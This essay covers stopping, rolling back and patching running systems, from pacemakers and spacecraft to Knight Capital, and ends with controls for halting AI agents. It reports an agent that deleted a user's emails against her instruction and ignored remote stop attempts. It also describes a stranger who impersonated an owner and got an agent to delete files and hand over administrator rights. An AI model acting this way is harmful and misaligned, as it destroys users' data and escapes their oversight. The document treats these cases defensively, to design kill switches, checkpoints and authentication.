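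A crash-only program is also slower because it has to save changes as it goes. Other programs often hold changes in memory, since writing each one to disk is slow, and save them during an orderly shutdown. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much damage a crash would otherwise do.

Deciding when to stop is much easier if stopping causes little loss. In the earlier example of expected losses, diagnosis was worthwhile because the wrong stop could cause a loss of 1,000. In a prototype by Candea and Fox, restarting one component took less than a second. When restarts are that quick, an operator can restart anything suspicious without first establishing that it has failed. But a restart doesn't repair data that the faulty component has already corrupted, and if all the waiting requests arrive at once, they can overload the component and bring it down again.

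### Checkpoints for AI agents

An AI agent rarely works inside one database. During a single task it may edit files, run programs, query a website and send messages, while its harness records the conversation and the completed steps. People often want to reverse part of this work. In a 2026 survey commissioned by Kore.ai, which sells software for building agents, 79% of respondents at businesses had reversed something an agent did (cited in *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

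Many agent systems therefore save checkpoints as they work. Returning to one is a rollback. Wu and colleagues examined 12 such systems and found three kinds of checkpoint, which differ in how much they save:

- **The agent's progress.** LangGraph and CrewAI save the conversation, the results so far and the steps still to do. They leave out the files that the agent is working on.
- **The agent's files.** Hermes and Cline, which can both edit code, save the files in a project. They generally leave out running programs and files elsewhere on the computer, and Hermes also skips any file larger than 10 megabytes.
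- **The whole working environment.** E2B runs the agent's programs on an isolated virtual computer and saves both its files and its memory, including programs that are running.

None of them saves the state of the outside world. A rollback can therefore restore every item in the checkpoint and still produce a combination that never existed, such as today's mailbox with yesterday's instructions. Wu and colleagues identified five ways this can happen and tested for them by running 347 tasks on each of the five systems named above, a total of 1,735 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each problem appeared.

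| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent's notes record that it has checked a file, but the file has gone back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a repair and its test, and the code from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
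| The agent acts differently the second time | A random selection of tests found a defect the first time, but misses it in the repeat | 67.7% |
| The agent's record of an outside action is gone | The agent creates a second access key, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it | 2.3% |

In each run, the researchers let the agent finish its task, chose one of its checkpoints at random and restored it using the system's own rollback feature. AI agents looked for problems and then confirmed them by replaying the work. The researchers also inspected all the runs by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported problems were real.

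These percentages include any change that could make the task fail or alter its outcome, which covers much more than security breaches, so they don't measure how often a rollback does damage. Operators may also choose their checkpoints more carefully than at random. But the 2.3% is probably too low for agents that pay bills or write to customers, because most of the test tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated surroundings. The researchers turned a sample of 30 findings into attacks, and all 30 worked.

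The kind of checkpoint made a large difference. Because E2B saves files and memory together at one moment, it showed neither of the first two problems in any run. In about 70% of runs with Hermes and Cline, the restored state mixed parts from different moments. Cline lets the user restore the files without the task history, or the history without the files. Hermes restores the chosen files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. Even with E2B, the agent acted differently after about half of the rollbacks.

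### A scan result that outlives the files

In one case in *Safe to Resume?*, an agent has to remove malicious code from a software project before its release. The agent deletes the code and runs a security scan, which the files pass. Later something goes wrong, and the user restores the files from a checkpoint made before the clean-up. This brings back the malicious code, but the conversation still contains the successful scan, so the agent releases the project.

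The scan and the checkpoint were both accurate. The mistake is applying the scan's result to files it never covered. A safer harness would store the result with a fingerprint of the scanned files, a short code computed from their contents, and require a new scan whenever the fingerprint no longer matched. Alternatively, it could discard every test result after a rollback, which is simpler but repeats some work.

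Vague wording in an agent's notes causes similar trouble. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, most often "now" and "current state". After a rollback, "now" refers to a different time. The researchers recommend recording specific times and versions in checkpoints.

### One approval, two payments

In another case, a user approves an invoice and the agent's harness saves a checkpoint. The agent pays the invoice, but a failure interrupts it before the next checkpoint. When it resumes, its records include the approval but not the payment, so it pays again, although the user approved only one payment.

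Saving the checkpoint before making a payment, much as a write-ahead log records a change before it is applied, does not solve the problem. The researchers tried both orders on 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each task between the action and the checkpoint. When the action came first, 90 tasks went wrong after the agent resumed. When the checkpoint came first, 93 did, typically because the agent's records showed an action that it had never carried out. The interruption always came at the worst moment, so these figures don't measure how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

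A database can use its log to recover from a crash because it controls both the log and the data, and can bring them back into agreement. An agent's harness does not control the bank's records, so it needs the bank's help to avoid paying twice. For instance, the harness can attach a payment number to the user's approval and save it before the first attempt. If the agent then resumes from the old checkpoint and tries to pay again, it sends the same number, and the bank can recognise the repeat. If a service offers nothing like this, the operator should check with it whether the action has already happened before letting the agent continue.

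## Changing the program while the machine runs

Restarting a program from a checkpoint also brings back whatever bug made somebody stop it. Engineers have to change the program to remove the bug, sometimes while the machine is running. A pacemaker must keep pacing during the change, and a spacecraft must keep its antenna pointed at Earth. Less may be at stake on an ordinary computer. *Livepatch*, the Linux kernel documentation on changing the operating system's core without restarting it, gives long scientific calculations and heavy load as reasons to avoid a restart.

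When a machine is doing harm quickly, stopping it is usually the better first step, because engineers need time to write a repair and check it. Changing a program as it runs also raises three problems that are easier to solve with the machine at rest:

- The machine may begin a job with the old code and finish it with the new.
- The data in memory suits the old code. If the old program set a timer to 30, meaning seconds, and the new one counts in milliseconds, the timer runs out almost at once.
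- The new program may fail. The machine then needs a way back to the old one, perhaps after the new one has already changed the data.

### Finding a moment when nothing uses the old code

In 1990 the computer scientists Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee published a condition for safely replacing one component of a running system whose components send each other requests. They defined a transaction as any exchange of messages that does a job and ends within a limited time. Unlike a database transaction, it may take effect only in part.

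Their condition is quiescence, in which a component has no work in progress and will start none, either for itself or for others. The system reaches it as follows:

1. The component stops starting transactions and finishes those it has already started. It still answers requests from other components.
2. Every component that might send it a request, directly or through others, does the same.
3. Once all their transactions have finished, no component is waiting for an answer from the one to be replaced, and none will ask for one. That component is now quiescent.
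4. The operators replace it, convert its data and connect the new version.
5. All the components may start transactions again.

The components have to keep answering requests during the first two steps. If one stopped, another might wait forever for its answer, and the system would never reach step 3. The same would happen if a transaction never ended.

Replacing a component while it is idle can still break a request in progress. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues give an example in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*. A website's front page requests a token, a short code proving that the user has logged in, from a login component. It passes the token to a processing component, which has the login component verify it. The login component is idle between issuing the token and verifying it. If the operators replace it then with a version that uses stronger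 encryption, the new version cannot verify the old version's token, and the user's request fails. Under Kramer and Magee's rule, the operators must wait until the front page and the processing component have both finished, so the same version issues and verifies the token.

However, those two components can't start anything new until the change is over. Wermelinger proposed freezing particular connections instead of whole components, to keep more of the system working. Another rule, called tranquillity, lets operators replace a component during a transaction if the component has finished its part or not yet begun it. Baresi and colleagues show that in the login example, this rule would wrongly allow the change after the component issues the token but before it verifies it, because the rule treats the two requests as parts of separate jobs. They propose that each transaction, and all the smaller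 ones it sets off, should use a single version of the component throughout. Operators can then replace the login component before it issues the token or after it verifies it, without holding up everything else.

No rule of this kind can permit every safe change and forbid every unsafe one. Baresi and colleagues prove this with a job that calculates *g*(*g*(2)) and should produce 0. The old version of *g* always returns 0. The new version returns 1 for 2 and 0 for 1, and for any other number it first runs some other program, *h*, and then returns 0. Either version alone gives the right result, because *g*(0) is 0 in the old version, while *g*(2) is 1 and *g*(1) is 0 in the new one.

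Suppose the operators replace *g* between the two calculations. The old version has returned 0, so the new version receives 0 and runs *h*. The job finishes only if *h* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, so no general method can determine for every change whether it is safe. Practical rules therefore sometimes make operators wait when they could safely have gone ahead.

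### How Linux moves to new code one task at a time

An operating system's core, or kernel, serves every program on the computer, so making the whole kernel quiescent would hold up all of them. *The Case for DBMS Live Patching* (2024), a paper on changing databases as they run, compares two ways to switch a multithreaded program to new code. With global quiescence, each thread waits at a safe point until all the others have reached one, and then they switch together, so a single long query can keep every other user waiting. With local quiescence, each thread switches at its own safe point without waiting for the others.

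Linux takes the local approach. A live patch contains new versions of particular functions, the named pieces of code that make up the kernel, and redirects calls from the old versions to the new. The kernel decides separately for each task, meaning each running program or thread, when the redirection should begin:

1. It looks at the tasks that are asleep. Each has a stack, which records the functions that the task has entered but not finished. If none of the old functions is on it, the kernel switches the task to the new code.
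2. If an old function is on the stack, the kernel leaves that task alone and tries again later.
3. It also switches a task whenever the task leaves the kernel and returns to its own program, because it then has no kernel function half finished.

Most patches finish within a few seconds, but one task asleep inside an old function can delay a patch indefinitely. The kernel wakes such tasks every 15 seconds so they can switch to the new code. If that doesn't work, the administrator can cancel the patch, and the tasks that have already switched go back to the old code.

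The administrator can also force the patch, which makes the kernel treat every task as switched even if one is still inside an old function. The Linux kernel documentation warns that this can harm the system and tells administrators to get clearance from the patch's supplier first. Afterwards they should apply no more live patches and plan a restart, so forcing a patch usually leads to the interruption it was supposed to avoid.

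Local switching works best for small repairs, such as adding a missing check to one function. During the changeover, some tasks run the old code while others run the new, so both versions must work with any data they share. If a patch changes what that data means, the affected tasks need to switch together while the shared structures are empty.

### Converting data and returning to an old copy

If the structures already hold data, the new version needs a way to convert it. Baresi and colleagues describe this as a function that takes the old component's state and produces the new component's starting state. For the timer, the function would multiply by 1,000. Conversion is harder when the old program recorded payments without a currency and the new one requires it, because somebody has to supply the missing information.

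Converting the data may also lose information. If a new program stores temperatures in whole degrees, switching back to the old program won't recover the decimals. Keeping a copy of the old data preserves them, but the copy lacks everything that has happened since the change.

Returning to the old code is simpler if the machine has enough memory for two complete copies of its program. It can then run one while engineers replace the other. A typical update works like this:

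1. The machine receives the new program into the spare part of its memory while the old program keeps running.
2. It checks that the new program arrived complete and came from an authorised sender.
3. It restarts with the new program on trial and starts a timer.
4. If the new program confirms in time that it is working, the machine keeps it.
5. If the timer runs out, the machine restarts with the old program, without waiting for instructions.

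The confirmation should test the function that operators most need. A new program might start correctly but be unable to receive commands, and if starting were enough to pass the trial, the operators would lose the machine. Requiring a command from the operators before the machine accepts the new program is safer, although on Voyager 1 the timer would then have to run for more than two days.

A weak point of this arrangement is the small program that chooses between the copies. Engineers avoid changing it because a mistake there could prevent either copy from starting. A restart also interrupts the machine briefly, so a device that cannot pause needs a simpler way to keep working during the restart.

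### Updating a pacemaker inside a patient

Abbott's pacemakers had such a fallback when the company issued new software for them in August 2017 to fix a security flaw. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), a notice from the US regulator of medical devices, explains that someone with commercially available equipment could have sent the pacemakers radio commands that ran down their batteries or changed their pacing. The flaw affected 465,000 implanted devices in the United States, though nobody had reported any harm to a patient. With the new software, any device that tries to communicate with the pacemaker must first prove it is authorised.

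Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute, then returned to the patient's own settings.

The notice gives the rates of several malfunctions, based on the manufacturer's earlier updates. The table shows how many of each to expect if everyone with an affected pacemaker gets the update. The worldwide column uses the total of about 750,000 devices from ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*.

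| Malfunction | Rate | Expected in the US | Expected worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the pacemaker reloads its old software | 0.161% | 749 | about 1,200 |
| The pacemaker loses the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 | about 170 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 | about 22 |

If no pacemaker had more than one of these problems, about six in seven malfunctions would end with the old software back in place. The pacemaker would still work, but it would also still have the security flaw. Without the automatic return to the old software, many of those incomplete updates could have made the pacemaker fail completely.

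The expected numbers apply only if every patient has the update and it goes as well as earlier ones did. The notice does not give the number of updates used to calculate the rates. A rate of 0.003% is about one in 33,000, so it may be based on very few failures, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

The FDA advised doctors and patients to weigh the benefits and risks of the update at the next regular visit, rather than telling every patient to have it. They were to consider the age of the device, the patient's preference and how far the patient depended on pacing. For patients who depended on pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update in a clinic with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker at hand. Staff were to save the settings beforehand and check afterwards that the pacemaker had kept them and had left backup mode. These checks are important because pacemakers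 have malfunctioned when clinicians communicated with them after an update, according to *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices*.

If an attack would do as much harm as a complete failure, and the update removes all risk of attack, the update is worthwhile for a patient whose chance of being attacked over the pacemaker's remaining life is above one in 33,000. This counts only complete failures among the update's risks. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital, which was not recommending the update, put the chance of an attack at one in a billion. That would make the update about 30,000 times as dangerous as the flaw. But Zweibel's figure was not a measurement, and the FDA's Suzanne Schwartz, who called the security risk "unacceptable", warned doctors not to assume it was negligible.

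If a pacemaker fails during an update, staff are there to take over the pacing, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. This favours the update. But an attacker would have to be close to the patient, and a patient who waits can still have the update later if somebody starts attacking pacemakers. The case for waiting is harder to dismiss for patients whose hearts can't manage without pacing, because a failure is most dangerous for them.

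By October 2017 the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none with serious harm, according to Fox Business. Abbott declined to say how many patients had received the update, so nobody could calculate a malfunction rate from the reports. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which a quarter of patients had the update at their next visit and none had a pacing failure. That is encouraging, but if 0.003% of updates cause a complete failure, it takes about 100,000 updates to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Experts quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *3 lessons for the FDA following Abbott’s cybersecurity recall* wanted a public pilot to measure the risks as clinics began the updates.

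*Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* reports that when Abbott updated its implanted defibrillators in 2018, some could not accept the new software, so the company offered to switch off their radios. This shuts out attackers, but it also stops doctors from checking the device remotely.

### Repairing Voyager 1 around a failed chip

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1, which no one can reach to repair, stopped sending readable science and engineering data. It was still receiving commands, and NASA (2024) traced the problem to the one of its three computers that packages data for transmission.

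In early March 2024 the engineers sent a command that prompted the spacecraft to return the contents of that computer's memory, including its program. About 3% of the memory was corrupted. The team suspected a single chip, which might have been hit by a particle from space or worn out after 46 years. They didn't need to find out which, because either way the repair was to move the lost code to memory that still worked.

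No free space was large enough for all of the code, so the engineers divided it into sections, stored them in different places, and adjusted them so that they still worked together. They also had to correct every reference to the old locations elsewhere in the memory, because a single missed reference could send the computer back into the damaged memory. For example, if an instruction sent the computer to location 500 and the code there had moved to location 2,100, they had to change the instruction to match.

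They moved the code for engineering data first, on 18 April. A signal took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft and as long to return, so they waited 45 hours for the result. On 20 April they received the first usable engineering data in five months. They went on to the other sections, including the code for science data, only after that.

### A change that could not be made in steps

In 2026 the Voyager team had to make a change they could not divide up this way. Each probe gets its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium and loses about 4 watts of power a year. The supply was 470 watts at launch and is now about two-thirds of that (Popular Science, 2026). To save power without shutting down another instrument, the engineers planned to turn off three devices and turn on three others that use less.

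All six devices help to keep the spacecraft warm. NASA JPL explains that the team had to swap all three at once to save power and keep the heat properly distributed. Turning off the old devices first could have let parts of the spacecraft get too cold, and turning on the new ones first would have drawn more power from a supply with little to spare. The team nicknamed the operation the "Big Bang".

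The team tried the swap on Voyager 2 first. After tests in May and June, they sent the final commands on 9 July, The Indian Express reports. The swap replaced two heaters and a tape recorder, which the team had kept on mainly for its warmth. They also changed the software so that the spacecraft would keep the new arrangement if it went into safe mode. Otherwise an unrelated fault might have switched the old devices back on when there was less power to spare for them.

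Voyager 1 had its own power and temperature tests, and the engineers made the swap there in early September. Without the swap, they would have had to turn off another of the probe's instruments as early as summer 2027. NASA received no signal from Voyager 1 for 48 hours that October and had not found the cause.

### The correction that lost Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had orbited Mars for years when its operators lost it by trying to correct a trivial error. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the loss to September 2005. The spacecraft had a main control system and a backup, which were supposed to hold identical settings. Operators updated one setting on the two systems at different times and entered it with slightly different precision. The setting determined where the main antenna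 should point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's version of safe mode.

The difference was too small to matter, but the team decided to correct it after a later memory readout revealed it. In June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. It overwrote the setting that kept the solar panels from turning too far and the one that gave the antenna's direction in contingency mode. Nothing went visibly wrong for five months, because the spacecraft had not yet needed either setting.

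On 2 November a routine command to turn the solar panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The spacecraft's software treated this as a jammed panel and went into contingency mode, which turned the spacecraft so that the Sun shone directly on one of its two batteries. The battery overheated, and the power software wrongly classified the heat as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not run the spacecraft alone, and both were probably flat within 12 hours.

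The operators had little chance to help. At the first contact that day, telemetry showed many alarms, but the panel was turning freely on its backup controller and nothing suggested immediate danger. At the next contact, two hours later, they found no signal. The bad setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth, so the spacecraft could not transmit a warning that its battery was overheating.

The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the mistakes. NASA had cut the mission's staff and budget over the years, as is usual for old spacecraft, but the board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss. The correction may not have been worth making, since leaving the two settings slightly different would have done no harm, and every direct write to memory carries some risk of changing the wrong location.

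### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The operators of Mars Global Surveyor did not know they had made a mistake. On 1 August 2012, the staff of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, could see that something was wrong but changed the wrong part of the system. The US markets regulator, the SEC, describes the error in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

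Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which after the change would not stop when the order was filled.

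In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to start on 1 August. The code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure at Knight required a check. On the missed server, the flag would still turn on Power Peg.

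Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth continuously sent orders for shares that Knight's customers had already bought or sold. Staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. But marked orders were still arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

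Rolling back to the old program was risky for Knight because it left the incoming orders unchanged, and they used the flag in its new sense. Those orders could activate old code that had been harmless only while no order did so. Restoring an AI agent's files but not its notes creates the same mismatch.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC order does not give the time of the failed correction, so it is impossible to tell how much that step added to the loss. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It also found that the router had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, which could have revealed the fault whatever its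 cause.

### Why some of these changes worked

Both the Voyager and Mars Global Surveyor teams had a memory readout, and the Mars team's readout led them to make the fatal correction, so a readout alone does not explain Voyager's repair. The more important difference was whether each team could check its change afterwards. Voyager's engineers first restored the code that produced engineering data, so the next signal would show whether it worked. The Mars team changed settings that the spacecraft would use only in an emergency, which normal operation could not test. Reading the memory again after the upload could have revealed the mistake while the antenna still pointed at Earth.

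Making a change in stages likewise helps only if each stage is properly tested. The Voyager team ran the new power arrangement on one spacecraft before trying it on the other. Knight also worked in stages, over several days, but the trading programme that used the flag had not yet started. The missed server presumably behaved normally until the morning of 1 August, and the first signs of trouble were in the emails.

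The successful changes also had some protection if they went wrong. A pacemaker could pace at 67 beats a minute and reload its old software. Voyager 1 was already sending unusable data, so a failed repair to that computer would probably have left things much as they were. The Voyager repair is therefore weaker evidence for the engineers' method, since they had less to lose than the Mars team, who were changing a working spacecraft.

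Voyager's engineers could also spend five months on the problem, because the spacecraft was stable and waiting did little further damage. Knight was losing more money every minute. Disconnecting the router would have left some customers' orders unfilled, but the router normally handled only about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and staff could then have compared the eight servers without adding to the loss.

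## Stopping an AI agent at work

Knight's staff could in principle have read their router's code to work out what it would do next. Nobody can predict an AI agent's next action this way, because that action comes from a model. But the model can act only through its harness, which is ordinary software, so an operator who controls the harness can stop the agent without knowing what the model would have done.

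### How an agent runs

An agent works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model a text containing the user's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser.
2. The model produces more text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to delete 50 emails.
3. The harness checks the request against its own rules, then carries it out or refuses it.
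4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and returns to the first step. The loop ends when the model gives an answer with no request in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

When a user types "stop", a simple harness just adds the message to the conversation as more text for the model to consider. The agent stops only if the model then makes no further requests. It may carry on, particularly if the rest of the conversation is about finishing the job. The message may also reach the model too late. Some harnesses hold new messages until the current task is over, and a single request can start a program that deletes thousands of emails before the model runs again.

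A better harness carries out a "stop" command itself, whatever the model replies. It checks for the command before every call to the model and every use of a tool, and it ends any program it has started.

Suppose an agent is deleting 3,000 emails, 50 at a time, and each turn of the loop takes five seconds. If the harness checks for a stop message at every turn, the agent deletes at most 50 more emails after the user presses stop. If the harness holds the message until the task is over, the agent can delete all 3,000 in five minutes.

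### The inbox that an agent emptied

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using OpenClaw, agent software that ran on a Mac Mini. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had told the agent to pause and ask for confirmation before acting. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and, by her account, deleted everything.

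The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. According to the entry, Yue repeatedly tried to stop the agent remotely and, when that failed, ran to the computer and stopped it there.

An agent can lose an instruction when its conversation gets too long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the harness shortens the conversation, often by replacing the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask me first", the model no longer receives that instruction. This would explain why the agent followed Yue's instruction in the test inbox but not in the real one, which probably produced a much longer conversation.

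The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of this problem in August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks, but tells organisations not to rely on instructions alone.

The harness could have enforced Yue's rule. For example, it could have let the agent read the mailbox and propose a list of emails to delete, while a separate program deleted only those that Yue had ticked. Then, even if the model had lost the instruction, no emails would have been at risk.

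She might also have been able to use her phone to stop the deletions without messaging the agent. If the agent had its own access key for the mailbox, she could have shut it out by cancelling the key through the email provider. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's technology regulator recommends running kill switches in a separate part of the system that the agent cannot tamper with.

### Six places to halt an agent

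Perez lists six places where somebody can halt a running agent, and none of them stops everything.

| Where | What stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New requests | Requests that the model has already made | The model's provider |
| The connections to tools | The use of one tool | The agent may try again, or use a different tool | The organisation using the agent |
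| The server running the harness | The agent's loop | Requests already sent; the harness may also start again elsewhere | That organisation, or a cloud company |
| The servers running the model | All of the model's answers | The harness, with its earlier requests | The model's provider |
| The processors | Work on any processors that somebody can withhold | Processors already sold, since export controls cover buying them and not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
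| The power supply | The equipment on that supply | Anything the agent has set going elsewhere | The electricity company or data centre |

Most organisations can act fastest by cutting the agent's connections to tools, which they usually control themselves. However, they need to know every route the agent can take. An agent that has lost its email tool might open the same mailbox in a web browser. Cancelling its access at the mailbox itself closes both routes, unless the agent also has the owner's password.

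A model's provider can act more broadly, but it may not know what the agent is doing or which of its customers' agents is causing trouble. Shutting down the servers would cut off the agent's access to the model, along with everyone else's. Blocking one customer's account is more precise, but the agent could continue if its harness can switch to another provider's model.

The strictest network arrangement that the NCSC describes has no outside connections and runs the model on the organisation's own computers. The organisation then controls the first four places in the table, so it doesn't need to reach another company in an emergency. But it also loses the provider as a backup, so if its own staff miss a problem, nobody outside can switch off the model.

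The list leaves out the channels agents use to message one another, which Perez mentions separately. Blocking these channels could stop a group of agents from coordinating, although each might continue by itself.

Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. Incident databases probably exaggerate the problem, since they are unlikely to include an agent that somebody halted before it did any damage. Still, the finding suggests that giving somebody the legal power to order an agent stopped would often not have been enough.

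### An agent with payments in the queue

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. At 10:00 a clerk notices that some of the invoices contain a fraudster's bank details. The agent has already sent 12 payments, which the bank is processing, and has queued 40 more with a payment service for 10:30. It has also started three helper agents, which read invoices and add payments to the queue.

If the clerk ends only the main agent's program, the helpers may carry on adding payments. Blocking the model would silence all four agents if they depend on it, but the payment service would still send the 40 payments at 10:30, because it no longer needs the agents. The clerk could contain the problem in this order:

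1. Ask the payment service to hold the whole queue, while a colleague asks the bank to stop the 12 payments it is processing.
2. Cancel the agents' access to the payment service and to anything else they can change. If the helpers share the main agent's access, this also shuts out any that the clerk doesn't know about.
3. Pause the main agent, then the helpers, and block their network connections. If the clerk paused the helpers first, the main agent might start new ones.
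4. Copy the evidence, including the agents' conversations, the contents of their programs' memory, the harness's logs and the payment service's own records.
5. End the programs, and turn off anything that would restart them, such as a scheduled job.
6. Compare the agents' records with the bank's, and arrange compensating actions for the wrong payments that went through.

The clerk blocks the payments before copying the evidence because copying takes time, and copies the evidence before ending the programs because some of it exists only in memory. Suppose the agents send a $2,000 payment every 20 seconds. If the clerk spends two minutes copying before cutting off the agents' access, six more payments go out, worth $12,000 in total.

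Holding the whole queue also delays payments to honest suppliers. The delay usually does little harm by comparison, since the company can release a held payment later but may never recover money from a fraudster. If one of the 40 payments were urgent, the clerk could check that invoice by hand and pay it separately.

If the agents were doing harm that the clerk couldn't trace, the best first step would instead be to block all their network connections, even though this might interrupt some harmless work. Cutting the power would be worse, because it can damage the logs and leaves the queued payments in place. The NCSC recommends protecting logs and, where possible, making them impossible to alter. It also advises keeping records of network traffic as well as the agent's own transcript, so investigators can compare the two.

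To confirm that the stop has worked, the clerk should ask the payment service whether any new requests have arrived, and check after 10:30 that the queued payments have not gone out. The agents' reports cannot confirm this because they may leave out some helpers. Before restarting the agents, the company also needs to find out which invoices they have already paid, because agents resumed from an old checkpoint could pay some invoices twice.

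All this depends on the clerk having the authority, passwords and phone numbers to do it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's earlier advice to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it. The law does little to help several companies coordinate. Perez found that the EU's AI Act sets out who must notify whom, with deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents. The Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

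Preserving evidence also gets little attention in law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry when the government orders a stop. It has not become law, and according to Perez it doesn't specify the order in which to carry out its measures.

### Slowing, pausing, isolating and terminating

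The clerk had good evidence of fraud, but an operator often has only a suspicion. For example, an agent may be reading files it doesn't seem to need. Ending the task could waste hours of useful work. Researchers at IBM have proposed a "containment ladder", which starts with limits on how often the agent can use its tools and ends with a kill switch. In practice an operator has four main options.

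The mildest option is to slow the agent down. The harness might allow one request a minute instead of ten, which leaves more time to investigate. In the earlier example of expected losses, ten minutes of diagnosis was worthwhile only if the harm stayed below about 4.4 per minute. Slowing an agent to a tenth of its speed cuts harm of 10 per minute to 1, so diagnosis becomes the better choice. Slowing helps little if a single request can do serious damage.

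Pausing stops the loop but keeps the conversation, so the user can correct the agent and let it continue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users redirect it this way during a task. A harness should normally let a short request finish before pausing, in case the agent is halfway through replacing a file. The agent may need to check whether anything has changed before it resumes, because other people can edit the files or send messages during the pause.

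An isolated agent has no network connections or access to valuable data, though its program may still be running. Isolation suits cases where an intruder may control the agent, since investigators can study it while it can do little harm. It is less suitable if the agent is damaging files on the same computer, because the agent can still reach them.

Terminating an agent ends its programs and cancels its access for good. It is the right choice when the agent is causing harm quickly or the operator can't contain it in any other way. The operator doesn't have to try the milder steps first. Slowing Knight's router to a tenth of its speed could still have left the company losing $1 million a minute.

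Some of these responses have to be automatic. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes five seconds, that is about 18 seconds of warning. The harness could pause the agent in that time, but a person would struggle to read the log and reach a decision. The more often the monitor raises false alarms, the milder the automatic response should be, because slowing or briefly pausing the agent several times a day is tolerable but terminating it that often is not.

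Asking a person to approve each step avoids the need for a monitor, but people who see many harmless requests tend to start approving them without reading them. Requiring approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse is more practical. Developers must build the controls outside the model, and the organisation using the agent must decide which warnings justify which response. Whoever controls the computers must also be ready to reverse the agent's changes, because halting the agent does not undo them.

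The NCSC's advice covers both gradual and immediate responses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates it to 20 August and notes that formal guidance will replace it. For risky tasks, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for the agent and to monitor it in real time. It suggests that organisations may want to run their first experiments during office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

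An organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at once, even if it has milder measures. Turner reports that the NCSC expects this to involve more than ending the agent's program. The organisation may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. These measures act at several of the places on Perez's list, so if an agent survives one, another may still stop it. They don't cancel a payment that is waiting at another company.

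### Stop commands from strangers

An agent can also stop too readily. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. It had identified its owner mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

A stop command therefore needs authentication, a check that it came from the owner. One way is to give the owner's phone and the harness the same secret key. The phone uses the key to calculate a short code from the text of the command, and sends the code with the command. The harness repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. Each command also needs to name the agent and include a number that the owner has never used before. Otherwise a stranger could record a genuine command to pause the agent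 and send it again a week later.

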